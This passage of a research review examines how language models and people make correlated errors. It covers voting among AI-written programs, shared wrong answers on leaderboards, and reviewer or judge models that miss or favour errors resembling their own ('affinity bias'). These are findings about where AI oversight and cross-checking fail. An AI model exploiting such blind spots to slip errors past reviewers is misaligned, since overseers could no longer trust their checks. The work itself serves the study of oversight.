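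They then compared the remaining programs in pairs. For the average problem, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

Voting raised average reliability (the share of programs or groups that passed every test) slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. This was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups whose programs all came from one model got only about a quarter of the possible gain. In groups of three, all 12 models benefited more from voting with other models than from voting with more of their own programs.

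The researchers gave the model plain instructions for some programs, asked it to reason step by step for others, and told it to be unconventional for still others. Groups of programs that mixed these styles did barely better than groups that did not. Giving copies of one model different instructions is therefore probably a weak way to make them err differently, at least when they write code.

The evidence about programming languages is less consistent. Almeida and colleagues found that pairs of AI-written programs in C++ and Java failed together on 3n+1 even less often than independence would predict. But on Factovisors, among programs that failed on 1 input in 10,000, AI-written pairs in those two languages did worse than human-written pairs. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit from using different languages, and in the experiment by Ron and colleagues the circle mistake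 appeared in every language. Changing the language may prevent mistakes that come from the language, such as using a number type that is too small, but it would not correct a misconception about geometry.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs can fail on different inputs for the same reason. One problem asked about the arrangement of values on a grid. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement. Such programs can still correct each other in a vote because they do not all fail on the same inputs. But a reviewer with the same misconception might miss the fault in any of them.

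The study did not include the largest models available, and stronger models tended to have less in common with the others. Contest problems are also small and precisely worded. The researchers consider these the most favorable conditions for independence, because real software adds ambiguous requirements that several programmers may misread in the same way. But contest problems often depend on one difficult idea, which may make failures more alike than in ordinary programming.

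### Several programs or one good one

An organisation could spend its money on a single program instead of several that vote. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions were more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a separately written backup masked about 70% of the main program's failures, but they found too little published data to say whether the same effort would have achieved more in other ways.

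Language models change this comparison because extra programs are now cheap to produce and the differences between models are large. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair of models, which included GPT-OSS, reached only 0.97. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the entry tests ever failed, so any one of them would have been as good as the best vote. But it is hard to know beforehand which model is best for the task.

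A majority vote can be wrong more often than the best program alone, even if the programs fail independently. Suppose one program fails on 2% of inputs and two others each fail on 20%. The majority is wrong on about 4.6% of inputs, mostly because the two weaker programs sometimes both fail and outvote the better one.

The weaker programs can still be useful as checks. If an engineer compares the good program with just one of the others and investigates every disagreement, an error escapes only when both fail, on 0.4% of inputs. But the two disagree on about 21% of inputs, and most of those disagreements are false alarms. Whether a less accurate program helps therefore depends on whether its output counts as a vote or is only used to flag inputs for investigation, and on whether someone has time to investigate them.

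Keeping software teams independent can also make shared errors harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using separately written software on its 777 airliner because the company would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers. Such conversations are an important way of finding errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share. Boeing's reasoning resembles the case for letting a ship's crew overhear each other. Airbus did use separately written software on several of its aircraft.

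## Whether language models make the same mistakes

In the programming experiment by Ron and colleagues, 16 programs written by different AI coding tools failed on exactly the same inputs. If models also make the same mistakes in other kinds of work, an organisation that uses one developer's model to check another's will get less protection than it expects. Researchers have looked for shared mistakes in exam answers, forecasts and a card game.

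### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm, which covered 71 models, and one run by the company Hugging Face, which covered 349. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often both chose the same option. They used only these questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

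Questions on Helm have four options, so when two models both answer wrongly, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Agreement exceeded the random rate for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

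Whether models give the same wrong answers matters because people often look for errors by comparing two answers. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of these shared errors, comparing their answers will not reveal the error on 7.2% of all questions. On the other 4.8%, their answers differ, which gives a person a reason to investigate.

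On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer (by 6.6 percentage points) or a base architecture (by 7.6 points). On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two Helm models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on about 74% of their joint errors. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

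Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They built on an existing measure called error consistency. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 94%, that is 12 of the 18 points possible above chance, which gives an error consistency of 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the correlation *r*. But it treats two different wrong answers as a match. CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues propose, counts them as a disagreement and also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

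Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had ranked them randomly and independently. But some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and 20 accurate recruiters would have rejected them too. Agreement is evidence of a problem only if it exceeds the level good judges would reach independently, and that level is hard to define.

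### What counts as independent

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice may be the wrong baseline. Suppose 70% of the people who miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. Even if they had answered independently, two of them picked at random would agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), not far below the 60% on Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on such choices. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and an easiness *d* for each item. The chance of a correct response rises with *a*θ + *d*, where *a* reflects how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They treated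 each answer option as an item, so the estimates allow for tempting options as well as hard questions. They then checked whether pairs of models still erred together more often than these estimates predicted. On Helm, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

This does not prove that the models on Helm err independently, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked almost unrelated, because a question that all of the models missed counted as hard. As they added models from other developers, the difficulty estimates changed, and correlations among OpenAI's models appeared. Helm as a whole could have the same problem. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether its models err independently or nearly all share the same weaknesses.

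On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a more varied set of models, Jo and colleagues did find shared errors that difficulty could not explain. The models formed two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had built the models more than their accuracy or strongest subjects. But no statistical test can settle which baseline to use. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

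For a team trying to catch errors, the joint error rate matters more than its cause. If two models get the same 8% of cases wrong, neither catches those errors, whether the cause is a shared quirk or the difficulty of the cases. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for everyone, the team needs better evidence about it. If it is hard only for models with similar training, a different kind of checker, such as a person, could help.

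### Predicting which models fail together

An organisation choosing a second model would like to know which one is most likely to make different mistakes from the first, preferably without marking thousands of answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from how well the models' ordinary writing compresses. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6, the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per prompt from each.

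A compression program shortens a text by finding patterns that repeat. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is:

distance = (*C*(*x* and *y* together) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) ÷ the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

For example, if the texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 together, their distance is (1,500 − 1,000) ÷ 1,200, or 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would take 2,200 bytes together and their distance would be 1.

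Two texts can also seem far apart just because one uses more digits or punctuation. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts predicted. What remained reflected the order of the characters. Greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failure before this adjustment and with less after it.

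The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair, the researchers took the cases where at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often this would happen by chance, so a wrong answer that most models chose did not count as a link specific to that pair. The correction did not fully allow for some questions being harder than others, so shared difficulty may still account for part of the result.

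Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. This accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Excess agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen for their different writing would catch more errors.

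### What three copies are worth

Beaumaster and Schrater studied shared errors in a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on their teammates' hints. In this version, each of four players secretly follows one of two conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour means "play the newest card it touches", and a hint about number means "keep these cards". Convention B reverses these meanings. A player who misjudges a teammate's convention may cause that teammate to play a card the team needed to keep.

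Each player has three teammates who need to work out that player's convention. If only one of them gets it right, that teammate can still give the hint that saves an important card. The team is therefore redundant unless all three make the same mistake. Beaumaster and Schrater gave language models the record of the first two rounds of each of 250 games and asked them to identify every player's convention. They ran each model four times per game, which showed how often three copies would all be wrong about the same player.

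From these results they calculated an effective number of checkers. If each checker has an error rate *e* and their errors are independent, *n* checkers are all wrong with probability *eⁿ*. Setting *eⁿ* equal to the observed probability that all are wrong, and taking logarithms of both sides, gives:

effective number = ln(probability that all are wrong) ÷ ln(*e*)

Three copies of one model are equivalent to between 1 and 3 independent copies. The number is 3 if every case is equally hard, and 1 if the copies are either always right or always wrong on each case. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32.4% of the time, and three copies were all wrong 15.8% of the time. Dividing the logarithm of the second rate (−1.85) by that of the first (−1.13) gives 1.64 independent copies. The table covers only players who had received at least one hint, since the models had no evidence about the others.

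| Team of three | Average error rate | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
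| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Different models, Claude and GPT | 20% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error rate fell by almost two-thirds, but the rate at which all three copies were wrong fell by less than half. To see how this can happen, suppose a model is always wrong on 10% of cases and guesses at random between two answers on another 40%. It is wrong on 30% of cases, and three copies are all wrong on 15% (10% + 40% × 0.5³). If a better model gets all the guessed cases right but is still wrong on the same 10%, its error rate and the joint error rate both fall to 10%, so the second and third copies no longer help catch errors. Opus 5.5 was close to this extreme. When one copy misjudged a player, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

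A team with a low effective number can still be better than one with a higher number. Three copies of Opus 5.5 failed together less often than three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, because each copy of Opus was much more accurate. Someone choosing a team should compare how often the alternatives fail together.

By that standard, mixing models helped. All three members were wrong 7.5% of the time in teams of different Claude models, compared with 9.0% in teams of Opus 5.5 copies, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average. Replacing some of the Claude models with GPT-5.4-mini, from a second developer, did not lower the rate further, although GPT-5.4-mini was also the least accurate model in the study.

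Beaumaster and Schrater also applied a baseline like the one Jo and colleagues tested, which allows for some players being harder to judge than others. This difference in difficulty accounted for most of the shared error. Across all players, copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as the baseline predicted, while mixed teams did so about as often as predicted. Mixing models therefore removed the errors peculiar to one model but not those due to players being hard to judge.

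Letting the model reason for longer did not help. At its highest setting, Opus 5.5 produced 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate about players who had received hints, and three copies were still worth only 1.10. When the researchers swapped the definitions of the two conventions, three copies were worth between 1.08 and 1.51, so the result did not depend on one particular prompt. But it comes from a single game, and copies may disagree more or less on other tasks.

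### When shared errors do less harm

Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general rule for errors that tend to occur together. Such errors do less harm than separate ones if the first error makes the second less damaging, and more harm if it makes the second more damaging.

The first case includes jobs that fail if any one of several beliefs is wrong, as in the two-belief example at the beginning. Hanabi teams mostly face the second case, because one player who judges a teammate correctly can make up for two who do not. When the researchers gave all three observers the same wrong beliefs instead of separate ones, without changing their accuracy, teams with more than one life lost 28% to 36% more of their critical cards.

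Sharing errors has two opposing effects on a team with only one life. One misjudgement can end the game, and shared errors affect fewer different players, so fewer games end that way. But when a shared error occurs, nobody can save the cards. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted that sharing errors would help such teams on balance, but found that the two effects cancelled out.

### Larger groups of newer models

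More recent models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between different Gemini models.

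The researchers calculate the effective number of checkers as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which makes these three models equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.41, independent checkers. This formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise, so its results cannot be compared with those from Hanabi. For two checkers with *r* = 0.5, it gives 1.33 however accurate they are. The formula based on joint failure gives 1.32 if each checker misses 20% of errors, but 1.15 if each misses 1%.

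Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models whose parameters are public made different errors from the strongest models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to six strong ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote of just GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models answer a set of questions, with four equally likely outcomes on each question: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or only the third is wrong. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three are wrong together a quarter of the time. Now suppose the four equally likely outcomes are that no model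 is wrong, or that exactly two are wrong, in any of the three possible pairs. Each model and each pair has the same error rate as before, but all three are never wrong together.

Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. However, some of the 17 joint failures could be due to the grading or to mistakes in the answer key. The best model scored just 83.6%, and Chen acknowledges that automatic grading is sensitive to how the software extracts an answer.

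The format of the questions also affected how often all the models failed on the same question. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice science question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it, and in a large group at least one usually does. Most real work has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole group fails.

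Even when a model in a group is right, the others may outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Different models still share fewer errors than repeated runs of the same model. In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between runs of the best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If each run is wrong 20% of the time, a second run of the same model will also be wrong on about 84% of the questions the first run missed, and a different model on about 54%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for rough numerical estimates by small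 models, with correlations of about 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. When the researchers subtracted each model's average estimate for a question, the remaining errors were almost unrelated between runs. Averaging many runs of one model therefore removes the random variation between them but leaves the model's usual error on each question.

Studies differ on how much a shared developer matters. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between families. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini seemed almost independent. Their deviations across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while those of the other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini also performed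 best, contrary to the trend that Kim and colleagues found. But when two models deviate very little, more of their deviation may be due to chance, which would lower the correlation.

### How people compare

People share errors too, for some of the same reasons. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed three existing datasets in which people labelled small images, identified the emotion an actor was portraying, or forecast world events. Three people who labelled the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For the emotions and the forecasts, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often.

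As with the models, choosing more accurate people reduced joint failures much less than independence predicted. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three people were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been 0.15%. Independence also predicts 0.15% for three copies of Opus 5.5 in Hanabi, but the copies were all wrong 9.0% of the time, about three times as often as the forecasters. By the formula used for the copies, three of these forecasters were worth about 1.6 independent ones, compared with 1.11 for the copies. This suggests that people err more independently than copies of a model, but forecasting world events and reading hints in a card game are very different tasks.

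*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on the same everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word could make both people and models more or less accurate, and different models made highly consistent errors. Some cases are therefore probably hard for both models and people, which limits how much a human checker can add.

The forecasting organisers randomly assigned people to different kinds of training. After allowing for question difficulty and forecasters' accuracy, people with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training. But forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Three teammates were all wrong 1.21 times as often. People may not have joined teams at random, so teammates might have been alike to begin with.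 Still, the result fits a finding from hospitals, where nurses who already knew a colleague's answer were poor at catching its errors.

Shared training may still be harmful for models. The forecasters took the same course but brought different educations, jobs and reading to it. Copies of a model have no such differences, and models from different developers learn from much of the same public text.

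### Whether models' errors pass to people

If many people consult models that make the same mistakes, their own judgements may also become less independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. An error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

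This method can exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Part of the 0.77 may therefore reflect events that were hard for anyone to foresee. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from other research.

To see whether models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the models were often right, so a crowd learning about events would have moved the same way. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between their forecasts. The 95% confidence interval runs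 from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that models had no influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when none of the three models existed yet. Forecasters could have consulted only earlier models, whose errors may have been different.

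Errors may also have passed in the other direction, from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models had similar biases across topics, with a correlation of 0.87. For instance, both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from what people had written. If so, someone who asks a model for a second opinion may get their own mistake back. But the correlation is based on only five topics, and only 16 of the early questions were about technology.

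The mammography experiments are better evidence that people adopt a model's errors, because the researchers controlled what each reader saw. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, even experienced readers missed it much more often than they did without the AI. If hospitals used different systems that overlooked the same cancers, readers at all those hospitals might start to miss those cancers too.

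## Whether a model can catch errors made by its own copy

Most studies of shared errors have models answer the same questions separately, whereas a reviewer sees a finished answer and decides whether to accept it. A copy that would have made the same mistake might still notice it when reviewing, as people catch some of their own typing errors when they proofread. Or it might accept the mistake because it would have given the same answer. Many operators run one model as both author and reviewer, so they need to know which happens more often.

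The four conditions of detection help separate the possible causes of failure. An operator can easily change what a reviewing copy can access, and can direct its attention with instructions. Its knowledge and perspective are harder to change because they come mostly from the parameters it shares with the author.

### Whether a copy knows enough to check

Some work is easier to check than to do. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires reading each row, column and block. A copy can therefore find a mistake in a grid that it could not have filled in itself. But checking the date of a treaty takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so a copy that learned the wrong date will probably accept the wrong date.

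Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this pattern in tests of 37 models on nine sets of problems. A solver model answered each problem, and a verifier model judged the answer right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowing facts.

The researchers measured how much a verifier helps as *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's usual accuracy when the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. For example, if the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, then 67% of the accepted answers are right (0.57 ÷ 0.85), a gain of 7 percentage points. If the verifier accepts only 30% of wrong answers, the gain is 23 points. When the researchers let solvers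 try up to ten times, the actual improvements closely followed the predicted ones.

Proofs are a harder test because a wrong step can look plausible. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians checked 1,860 steps in these solutions and marked 780 wrong. The researchers then had 29 models check the same steps. The weaker models accepted nearly every step, which suggests that a model needs some ability to solve such problems before it can check them.

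The three models that wrote the solutions also checked their own work. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is a low standard, though, because a reviewer that accepts every step would judge 58 of 100 steps correctly if 58 were right. A reviewer exceeds that score if it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones.

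### Whether models favour answers like their own

Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked those from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training models to reason made them better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

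A strong model might gain little from checking its own answers because it has already checked them. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any mistakes left after a model checks its work are ones it missed, and it is likely to miss many of them again.

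Shared blind spots seem to matter even when the verifier is a different model. For 108 pairs of models from different families, the researchers measured how similar the two models' solutions were. The more similar they were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers and the smaller the gain. A team that picks a reviewer from another developer may therefore still get one too similar to the model that wrote the solution. The models were small or medium-sized by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

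Goel and colleagues found the same tendency in models used as judges. Nine judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, again without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across all pairs, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

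Leaderboard developers often try to avoid this bias by not letting a judge mark its own answers. These results suggest that this is not enough, since a judge also favours models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias* and compare it to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training. If it would have given the same wrong answer, it will mark that answer right even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Both problems can leave errors uncaught, but they need different remedies. Rewriting the answer in another style might remove a preference for familiar wording, but it would not correct a shared misconception.

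The proof results suggest that self-review does not explain every missed error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own proofs than in the other two sets of proofs, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they were probably subtler. Gemini did show some sign of favouring its own correct work, accepting 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85% of those in GPT-5's.

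### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two

A team that has a text reviewed twice can use the model that wrote it for both reviews or a different model for one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Copies of Claude and models from other developers reviewed the texts in new sessions, without seeing how Claude had written them.

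| Reviews of each text | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The first Claude review caught 56 errors. A second Claude review caught only 8 more, while a GPT-5.4 review caught 29 that the first had missed. Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors, with 65 misses in common compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

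GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differed from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, which found 82 of the same 145 errors, and the difference between the two pairs could be due to chance. Claude wrote all the texts, so the experiment did not test whether Claude would be equally useful as a second reviewer of GPT-5.4's work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's texts, so using a different model did not always help.

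Song also could not check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and excluded one run of a related condition because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The program that matched findings to errors could count a finding as correct if it named the right line but did not identify the mistake. It also compared keywords in Korean, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's matches. The comparison in the table used some of the best runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

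Planted errors may also make a copy look better at catching errors than it is. A model asked to plant an error has to produce something it can recognise as wrong, but its natural mistakes include misconceptions, which look right to every copy. A reviewer that finds 37% of planted errors may therefore find a smaller share of the errors the author makes in ordinary work.

The advantage of a different reviewer depended on the kind of text. Song scored each review by combining the share of errors it found with the share of its complaints that were correct. Every reviewer from another developer scored higher than Claude on tutorials, but Claude scored higher than all of them on code, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Song's software attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in what the reviewer had learned, usually because the reviewer insisted that a real tool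 or feature did not exist.

### What the reviewer can see

Using a different model as the reviewer helps little if it cannot see the information that would expose the error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example in which someone asked an AI system the typical cost of adding a storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages but replied that they did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this answer approved it all three times. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

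The answer was clear and cautious but wrong, and a judge could catch the error only by comparing the answer with the passage. Similarly, a ship's plotter who received a single bearing and no chart would be unable to tell if the bearing was wrong.

Kumar and colleagues asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, whether 1,100 claims were supported by a source document. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it accepted, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Giving the cheapest judge the document therefore improved its score far more than switching to a more expensive judge would have.

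In a test on retrieved passages, a judge given only the source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, caught 98% as many errors as a judge given all of it. It raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms with little downside.

Giving the judge more material can also increase its false alarms. When it received a source for a different question, they rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. A correct reference answer helped with questions that have one right answer, but not with news summaries, which can be good in many ways. With only the original article, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences, but when a human-written summary was added, it flagged 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated anything missing from the reference as an error.

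Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can make the work worse. In one experiment, models had to meet requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, and then revise their responses.

| What the author received before revising | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| First draft, before any revision | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that could not see the instructions | 70% |
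| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| A program's exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

Few operators would hide the whole task from a reviewer, but many hide part of it, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. A judge that saw the user's request but not the requirements did nearly as much damage as one that saw none of the task. Showing the judge 63% of the requirements turned the loss into a gain of about 4 percentage points.

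The three researchers, from a company called Hosho, tested 81 numerical predictions derived from their theory, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set beforehand. The benefit of seeing the source is much better supported than the theory, since it appeared in all eleven datasets that made up the 1,100 claims.

### What the instructions ask for

A reviewer can fail to use evidence it has been given. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times as fast when the results section gave 2.25. Each paper still contained the contradicting evidence, so a careful reader could have found every error.

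Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review. Adding one sentence on what to cross-check, such as the numbers in the abstract against the tables, raised this to 22.2%. Similarly, the nurses caught many more wrong-patient errors once their checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity.

The models still missed 78% of the errors. They caught fewer when they also received the papers' figures, but gave the papers higher marks. Half the reviews written without the figures described figures anyway. Both models are old, and newer ones may check more carefully without the reminder. Alharbi counted only the planted errors that reviewers caught, so the audit does not show whether the extra sentence caused more false alarms. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although a human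 check of 63 judgements agreed with it 92% of the time.

More time to reason can also help. Pandit and colleagues scored gpt-oss-20B on how well it caught wrong steps in proofs and accepted correct ones. Its score rose from 60 to 71 when they let it reason for longer. Having up to 16 copies reason briefly and then vote made no meaningful difference. Longer reasoning didn't help Opus 5.5 in the card game. This may be because the evidence there was a few hints that the model had already considered, while a long proof has many steps that are easy to skip in a quick read.

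### Errors inherited from earlier stages

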